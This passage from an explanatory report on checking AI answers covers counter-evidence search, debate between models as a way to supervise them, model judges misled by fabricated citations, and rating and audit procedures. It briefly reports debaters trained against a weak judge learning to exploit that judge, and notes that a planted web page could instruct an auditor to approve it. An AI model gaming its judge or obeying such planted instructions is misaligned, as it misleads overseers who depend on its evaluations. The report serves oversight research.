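Deciding in advance when the search will stop probably takes the least effort of these measures. It prevents a system from searching until it finds a favourable passage, a practice that can make evidence against a claim look like evidence for it. Listing the documents the system read also takes little effort, and it lets evaluators judge how selective the answer was.

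Paywalls are harder to deal with. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release about an audit of health chatbots, estimates that only 30–50% of published studies are open-access or otherwise publicly available. If the rest have different results, more searches of the open web won't correct the imbalance.

A good review saves an evaluator most of this work, but the evaluator still needs to check it, because it may be out of date or written by people with a stake in the result.

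### Automatic searches for counter-evidence

The simplest way to automate the second step is to have a model write queries for and against the claim and retrieve documents for both sets. Many designs add a second agent, a model whose task is to challenge the first.

In *TRIO* (2026), one agent argues that the retrieved documents are enough to answer the question. Its opponent either concedes or argues that they aren't enough and proposes a new query. A third agent picks the more convincing argument. The system uses these exchanges to produce training data that teaches a model when to keep searching. However, the opponent only has to show that evidence is missing, which it could do by asking for more detail on the same side, without looking for a study that disagrees.

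*Tool-MAD* (2026) comes closer to a search for counter-evidence. Its agents check a claim using different search tools, and after the first round each rewrites its query in response to the other's previous answer. If one agent reports that magnesium helps and the other that it doesn't, each has a reason to look for what the other found. Agents that start with the same mistake have no such disagreement to prompt a search for counter-evidence.

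A judge then decides, based partly on two scores, one for how accurately each agent's answer reflects the documents it retrieved and one for how well it addresses the question. An agent that retrieved only favourable studies could score well on both.

Retrieval by stance means looking for material that takes a particular side. *R-Debater* (2025) does this to write debate speeches. One component looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions in the opponent's speeches, and another picks keywords for searching a database of debate material. A fact-checker could use a similar method to find objections. But a system that searches for material to help a speaker win will tend to find persuasive arguments, which may not be the best evidence.

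Systems also need a way to report that the evidence conflicts. *Debating Truth* (2025), which has several models debate whether a claim is true, includes a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Without such a verdict, a system has to call a half-true claim true or false. A system that has evidence from both sides also has to decide which sources to trust. Ge and colleagues' tests on CONFACT showed that descriptions of the sources can help.

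Searching both sides equally can misrepresent the balance of evidence. Suppose 190 studies support a claim and ten oppose it. If a system retrieves five from each side, the evidence looks evenly divided. To restore the true proportion, each retrieved study for the claim would have to count 38 times and each one against it twice, but web search engines don't provide the totals needed to calculate these weights. A neutral query gives at least a rough idea of the balance, so a system should use opposing queries to find counter-evidence and neutral ones to estimate how common it is.

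None of these systems can retrieve counter-evidence that nobody has written. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found that earlier research on automated fact-checking had largely ignored this problem. According to the paper, the evidence in realistic test data must be sufficient to refute the claim and must not come from an article in which fact-checkers have already refuted it. None of the datasets the paper surveyed met both requirements.

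The second requirement matters because misinformation often spreads before anyone has checked it. A model that learns to look for a fact-checker's verdict will do well on old claims but fail on new ones. In the paper's experiments, models trained on a large fact-checking dataset did rely on such leaked evidence. When there is no direct counter-evidence, professional fact-checkers use other methods, such as showing that the claim's source is unreliable.

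### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both suggested debate as a remedy for selective evidence. Menick and colleagues describe an opponent that exposes misleading quotations by finding others that count against the claim. In the invented ginger tea trial, such an opponent could quote the sentence about the group that drank hot water.

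The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people were no better at answering difficult multiple-choice questions about a text when shown arguments for two competing answers, followed by counter-arguments. A single round of arguments hadn't helped in an earlier experiment either. The paper warns that debate could even make people less accurate when they have little incentive to abstain if unsure.

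Later experiments used questions from the same collection, QuALITY, but hid the text from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 19 people took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Judges did significantly better with human debaters than with a human consultant (p = 0.04).

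*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The models argued for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

| Help available to the judge | People | Model judges |
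|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

(The figures are the share of questions that judges answered correctly, with the most persuasive debaters.)

The consultant is like a retrieval system that quotes evidence for its own answer. Verified quotations clearly helped, but people still chose the wrong answer 22% of the time. Adding an opponent with access to the same story cut that to 12%.

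Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of persuasiveness, which is more relevant to how developers train such systems. They had models write several arguments and kept the one that a preference model predicted the judge would like most, much as WebGPT's developers selected answers. Model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because debaters improved more when they argued for the correct answer. So training for approval may be less harmful when the judge hears both sides.

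*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether a model judge needs the two sides to argue with each other or only needs their evidence. With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When it assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the assessments, accuracy was 72%. When it read both consultants' arguments together, accuracy came close to that of debate, at around 77%, even though neither consultant had seen the other's arguments.

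Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing evidence for both answers. According to the paper, rebuttals may have added little because the debaters did not write useful ones or because the judge did not benefit from reading them. Either way, an interface that shows the best passage on each side might provide much of the benefit with less effort than a full debate.

### Debate without a hidden text

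The most recent experiments are less encouraging for automation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no private text to quote and could draw only on what the model had learned in training. About half of the human participants started with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one.

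People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't significant. These results don't prove that debate works better than consultancy. The percentages imply about 92 participants in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the difference of about nine points in final accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people who guessed wrong the first time and then guessed again.

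Combining several people's judgments after the debate seemed to help. In small groups, a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not help further.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers should therefore test a model judge before using debate with it.

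Several differences between the experiments probably contributed to the different results:

- **What the judge was missing.** In the successful reading experiments, the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, so nearly every quotation gave the judge new information. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when both had the same information.
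- **Whether the judge could trust the quotations.** A story is a fixed text, so software can verify each quotation. The judges in the 2026 experiments had no such check on the debaters' claims.
- **What the researchers compared debate with.** A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easier to beat than a judge who already does well alone.

*Two-Turn Debate* used shorter exchanges than the later studies, which may also have mattered. No experiment varied all of these factors, so it is unclear which was most important.

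*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is closer to what evaluators of AI answers do. It tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who held different prior beliefs. It prompted model judges to compare the quality and reliability of each side's evidence and to question the debaters between rounds. A judge can therefore ask whether a quoted trial had a comparison group before deciding how much weight to give it.

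### When both sides select their evidence

A debater has no reason to mention evidence that weakens its own case. Debate relies on the opponent to supply it, but the opponent may not find it or may lack the space to explain it. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters had 150 words per argument and worked from the same story. When debaters search the web instead, one might find a paper that the other can't open.

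Both debaters may leave out evidence that helps neither of them. Suppose one argues that magnesium improves sleep and the other that it has no effect, but the best trials are too small to tell. Both want the judge to reach a firm conclusion, so neither gains by pointing this out. The judge should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient, which also gives each debater a reason to expose the other's weak evidence.

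Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy on math problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Checking that quotations match the source word for word won't stop such debaters from trimming a real quotation so that it misleads.

### When the search finds nothing

Menick and colleagues propose a kind of debate in which a negative claim counts as supported if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. They add that statistical claims would need stronger methods.

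How much such a failure is worth depends on the search. Let *s* be the probability that the search finds apparent counter-evidence if the claim is false, and *f* the probability that it does so if the claim is true. If it finds none, then

odds after = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a claim is true, and *f* is 0.2 (all values here are invented). If a thorough search with *s* = 0.8 finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true rises to 80%, compared with only about 52% for a poor search with *s* = 0.25. For a false story that nobody has debunked, *s* may be barely higher than *f* even if the evaluator searches for hours.

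An evaluator can't calculate *s*, but they can test a search by checking whether it returns a relevant study they already know about. If the search misses that study, it has probably missed others. The record of queries also helps, because readers should be able to tell whether "No counter-evidence found" means one query and three results or twenty queries in four databases.

### When balance misleads

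Adding evidence against every claim would also mislead people. *A dangerous balancing act* says false balance is a bias that usually comes from trying to avoid bias. It quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who argued that balanced coverage weights each side according to the evidence. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes how news reports once made it seem that scientists were divided over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine when they were not. It finds the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 US announcement, when reporters presented the president's warnings about paracetamol and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

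AI answers can also have this fault. Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance for an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 responses and judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% of the total that they judged highly problematic. The ratings partly depended on whether a chatbot gave scientific and unscientific claims equal standing. Ticong (2026) reports in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* that the researchers found many responses that either departed from the scientific consensus or used hedging language that created a false balance.

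The 49.6% figure covers false balance and other faults, such as inaccurate or incomplete advice, so it doesn't measure how common false balance was. It may also overstate how often these faults occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They collected the responses in February 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

Open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic responses, compared with nine for closed questions. An open-ended question often asks for a list, and to fill it, a chatbot may include poorly supported treatments beside well-supported ones. A system that has to name arguments on both sides could make the same mistake.

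Giving each side equal space misleads readers when most of the evidence favours one side. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each of ten independent studies multiplies those odds by 4 if it is favourable or divides them by 4 if it isn't. With nine favourable studies and one unfavourable, the combined odds are 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. An answer that shows one study from each side leaves the reader at even odds. Real studies are rarely so independent, but the error is in the same direction.

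A system can mention counter-evidence without making a settled question look open if it states how much evidence there is on each side and how good it is. For example, it could write, "Nine trials found that the drug reduced pain, and one small trial found no effect." When a claim has no credible support, the system can say so and explain why some people believe it. When good studies disagree, it should describe the disagreement and, if possible, the reason, such as different doses or patients.

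## Combining the checks in a rating procedure

An evaluator with one important answer can work through all five checks by hand. A developer who has to grade thousands of answers can't, and has to decide which parts to leave to software and model judges. This is one way to divide the work:

| Check | Software | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Matches quotations, numbers and reference lists against saved pages | Not needed | Looks at unclear mismatches |
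| Context | Displays the neighbouring text, date and speaker | Finds sentences that may change the meaning | Decides whether they do |
| Support | Stores the passage next to the claim | Compares the two and quotes its evidence | Reviews rejections and a sample of approvals |
| Source | Looks up existing ratings | Collects what others report about the publisher | Judges unrated or disputed publishers |
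| Selection | Logs the queries and the documents read | Runs neutral and opposing searches | Weighs the results |

People should judge the cases that models handle badly, and a model's consistency across repeated runs can help identify them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. If more than 62% of the valid runs agreed, the researchers accepted the AI rater's majority verdict. Otherwise, they used a majority vote of human raters.

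Only 280 sentences went to people. On those, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI rater alone to 89.3%, while people alone reached 80.6%. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also tested only whether sentences were accurate. An AI rater could rate an answer as fair 50 times in a row because it was not given the evidence the answer left out.

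An automatic checker's rejections may need more human attention than its approvals. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Where their labels matched, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A likely reason, given by Huang and colleagues, is that checkers that rely on search snippets often default to "unsupported" when the search fails.

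Choosing which claims to check is harder to automate. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people and 11 models which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. The best model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. Only one person judged each pair, so the study did not measure how often people agree with each other. Still, a developer who lets a model pick the claims should probably add a rule to include claims with numbers.

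### Fabricated citations and model judges

Model judges can be misled by the citations they are supposed to check. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this authority bias and describes a test that adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers and checks whether the verdict changes. Early results conflicted. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites work in which judges treated even irrelevant references as a sign of quality. But in its own experiments, adding references to answers did not raise GPT-4o-mini's scores, and the model sometimes marked answers down for "unnecessary" citations.

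Newer judges are still vulnerable. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions. The wrong answer in each pair had fabricated citations and scholarly jargon, and the correct one had neither. These are the shares of pairs in which the judge picked the correct answer:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Prompt warns about citations | Judge reviews its own verdict |
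|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The same pairs were not tested without citations. But the judges were right 92–99% of the time when the wrong answers, which were also to TruthfulQA questions, merely sounded certain, so the citations probably caused most of the errors. Warning the judges beforehand helped more than having them review their verdicts afterwards. In a typical review, the judge identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still reported no error in its verdict.

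The benefit of the warning may be overstated, because citations appeared only in wrong answers. A judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%. A developer should also test the warning on pairs in which the correct answer has genuine citations. It also makes sense to run the software checks first, so that the judge never sees a fabricated reference that isn't labeled as fabricated.

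### How people and model judges respond to citations

In real answers, most citations lead to real papers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how such citations relate to the preferences of people and models. The study used 12,249 votes by researchers in SciArena, the comparison site for scientific questions, and 169 votes by PhD-level annotators in a smaller dataset, ResearchQA. Four open-weight models then judged the same pairs of answers in both orders.

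The researchers estimated how the chance of winning changes with the number of citations, the variety of sources and other features of an answer. Their model also allows for differences between the systems that wrote the answers and between types of question. They measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations to eight papers give H = 3, and eight citations to one paper give H = 0.

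The table shows the results for SciArena. Each figure is the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when an answer's lead on that feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets aren't statistically significant.

| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
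| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

Hou and colleagues found that people preferred varied sources but fewer citations overall, whereas SciArena's own analysis had shown a slight preference for more citations. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues hold variety constant, so a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again.

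All four models favoured variety more strongly than people did. This preference may not be good judgment, because eight papers about one trial, or eight chosen to support one side, also give H = 3. A system trained on such preferences could score well by spreading its citations over more papers without finding any new evidence.

In ResearchQA, people also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Having one standard deviation more mismatches than the competing answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points, but the models showed no comparably strong effect. Software can find these mismatches by comparing two lists, so this check doesn't need a model judge.

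The researchers then altered the reference lists in ResearchQA. Scrambled titles and wrong publication years lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9–20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2–4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. Yet a wrong link is the most serious of these faults for someone who wants to open the source. The judges also reacted less to future publication years than to wrong past ones, even though a future year is impossible.

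Hou and colleagues caution that their estimates for real answers are only correlations. The human judges could also open the cited sources, while the model judges saw only the answers. Giving the models access to those sources might therefore remove some of the differences between their judgments and people's.

### Explanations and wrong advice

A model judge can also give a human rater its verdict and an explanation, which saves time but may lead the rater to accept its mistakes. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from an AI fact-checker that gave the wrong verdict on half of them. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the system was, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation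 of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. Both explanations referred to specific parts of the evidence.

Explanations did not measurably increase reliance on wrong advice. Participants relied on wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty, and 35.5% with neither. Each group made about 275 such decisions, so the 4-point difference between the first and last groups has a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points. Explaining the verdict could still have increased reliance moderately.

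Explanations reduced checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had them. The researchers warn that explanations that cherry-pick evidence or take it out of context could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to such misuse, but people may find it harder to notice in longer or more complex documents. The study withheld the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

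Jain and colleagues did find that raters relied too much on an AI rater. They showed human raters different parts of its output for the sentences it was unsure about. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably lower their accuracy when it was wrong. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly, but significantly worse on those it had misjudged.

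The two studies used different comparison groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues compared assisted raters with people who had no AI help. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw the verdict, so that study can't show whether the verdict itself misleads people.

The combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the human raters were given quotations. Practice may account for some of this, because many raters could have taken part before, and accuracy reached 90.3% in a later round without AI help. By then, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters the AI's full output made them less accurate. A cautious design would show the evidence first and reveal the model's verdict only after the rater has entered their own. It should also compare assisted and unassisted raters again as they gain experience.

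### An example with 1,000 answers

How much could a full procedure achieve? Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed and each has one flaw. All the quotations are genuine, so a verbatim check finds none of these flaws. Four further checks each catch some flaws of their own kind, and each wrongly flags 5% of the 800 sound answers. (All the rates are invented.)

| Check | Flawed answers | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
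|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 60 | 80% | 48 | 12 |
| Context | 40 | 70% | 28 | 12 |
| Source | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Selection | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 65% | 130 | 70 |

If the false alarms are independent, their number is

800 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 148

The procedure approves the other 652 sound answers and the 70 flawed ones it missed. About 9.7% of the 722 approved answers are flawed, compared with 20% after a verbatim check alone. However, fewer than half of the 278 flagged answers are flawed, so a developer who discarded them all would lose more sound answers than flawed ones.

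Cherry-picking accounts for the largest number of missed flaws and probably takes the most work to check for. If evaluators skipped that check, 100 of the 786 answers they approved (12.7%) would be flawed.

There are fewer false alarms if the checks tend to make the same mistakes. If all four wrongly flag the same 40 sound answers, perhaps because of an unusual writing style, there are 40 false alarms instead of 148. The number of missed flaws stays at 70, because each flaw can be caught by only one check.

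Correlated misses matter when a second judge repeats the checks. If each judge misses a flaw with probability *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Flawed answers that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 1 | 70 |

An independent second judge would catch about 43 more flawed answers but raise false alarms to as many as 269. A judge with the same blind spots (the bottom row) would catch no more flawed answers. Two copies of one model are likely to be close to that case. Even different models can share a weakness, since fabricated citations fooled all three judges Yin and colleagues tested. A person who leaves the page to look up the publisher is more likely to make different mistakes.

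### Order and stopping

The checks should follow the order of the five questions, because later checks often depend on earlier ones. For example, if a quotation has lost a negation, any verdict on support that a rater reached before noticing the omission is worthless. The source check is an exception, since a team can look up common publishers in advance.

Running the checks in this order saves little time. Suppose people do all the work in the example, and the context, support, source and selection checks take 25, 20, 24 and 60 minutes per answer. Running every check on all 1,000 answers takes 2,150 hours. Stopping at the first flag takes about 1,850 hours in this order and 1,990 in reverse. The difference is small because most answers pass every check, so they need all four in any order.

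When to stop checking an answer depends on what the ratings are for. A company that only wants to keep bad answers from users can stop once a person confirms a serious flaw. A single unreviewed flag isn't enough, because more than half the flags in the example are wrong. A company collecting training data should finish all the checks, because stopping at an unsupported claim would miss any planted source in the same answer.

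Repeated rounds of checking also need a stopping rule. Huang and colleagues stop when the budget runs out or when accuracy on hidden test claims levels off. They also estimated how accurate the verdicts would have been if their experts had reviewed only some of the disagreements between the AI agents and the existing verdicts. After three rounds, accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the disagreements reviewed, 89.5% with three-quarters and 90.9% with all of them, so reviewing the last quarter added only 1.4 percentage points.

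### Separate grades and undecided verdicts

A single overall score can hide a serious flaw. If an answer gets five out of five for wording, context, support and source but one out of five for selection, its average is still 4.2. Overall scores from model judges are also unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score each response ten times, and found that the scores varied with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale.

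The form should therefore ask for a separate grade on each check. Most training methods need a single number or a preference, as WebGPT's did. The developer can calculate either from the grades with a fixed rule, such as failing any answer with a serious flaw in a central claim. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the developer can change it and recalculate without asking people to rate the answers again.

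Support and truth also need separate fields, because a supported claim can still be false. The audit instructions in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, call for separate verdicts on whether the agent's records support a claim and whether the claim is true.

Raters also need a way to say they can't decide. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forced choices with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider defensible. A forced choice makes a toss-up look like a firm judgment. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as wrong, which gives raters a reason to guess.

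Raters may choose "undecided" to avoid difficult work. A developer can limit this by stating when the option applies. If a wrong verdict is as bad as losing 50 minutes of work and sending the case to a specialist takes 10 minutes (invented figures), raters should choose "undecided" when they think their chance of being wrong is above 10/50, or 20%. Raters should also record on the form why they can't decide, because an unreadable page and two good studies that disagree need different responses.

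Evaluators should count undecided claims separately. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports the share of claims that nobody could verify and, separately, the share missing from the cited sources. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model check the facts behind scores it has already given and leave a score unchanged if the fact remains unresolved. This prevents a failed search from counting against a report, but the report's readers still need to know that the fact is unconfirmed.

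### Planted test items

Developers can measure raters' accuracy by mixing in claims whose status they already know. In Huang and colleagues' study, a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Some were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted errors, and others were narrow, clearly supported claims. Participants had to pass the tests to receive full pay. They knew there were tests, but not which claims were tests.

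An accuracy score depends partly on the mix of claims tested. There were four unsupported test claims for every supported one, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80% if any kind of rejection counted as correct. The experts' unaided 60.8% therefore doesn't indicate how well they would do on ordinary reports, where most claims are sound. It is better to report both the share of flawed items a rater catches and the share of sound items they approve.

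The tests should also cover every kind of flaw. It is easy to plant a claim that its source doesn't support, but testing whether raters notice cherry-picking requires a genuine quotation and counter-evidence that they could find. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often an individual rater catches flaws. If a rater catches 16 of 20 planted flaws, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

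Repeating an item tests consistency without requiring a known answer. Ando and Harada included two duplicates in each batch and kept only submissions with identical answers to both copies. This catches people who click at random, but not people who rely on the same unreliable website both times.

### What to record

To audit a verdict later, someone has to be able to see what the rater saw. The record should include:

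- the answer, its list of claims and the cited pages as they were at the time
- the verdict on each check, with the passage behind it and the reason for any "undecided"
- the queries used to look for counter-evidence, and where they ran
- who or what gave the verdict, including a model's version and prompt
- any later change, with the old verdict and the reason for the new one.

Two benchmarks already require some of these checks. *CompareDR* makes its model judge identify the evidence for every verdict except "insufficient material", and doesn't accept the model's memory or search snippets as proof. *AgenticFinBench* tells its auditor to treat any instructions inside a web page as material to examine, not as commands. Otherwise, someone could plant a page containing instructions to approve it, and the auditor might follow them.

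Huang and colleagues keep dated versions of their verdicts and a log of changes. They plan to have experts review the collection again once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed, in case the verdicts have come to reflect the tendencies of the models that proposed the changes.

An audit should include a random sample of approved answers, since reviewing only the flagged ones can't show which flawed answers the procedure missed. In the 1,000-answer example, auditors could estimate the share of approved answers that are flawed to within about four percentage points by thoroughly checking 200 of the 722.
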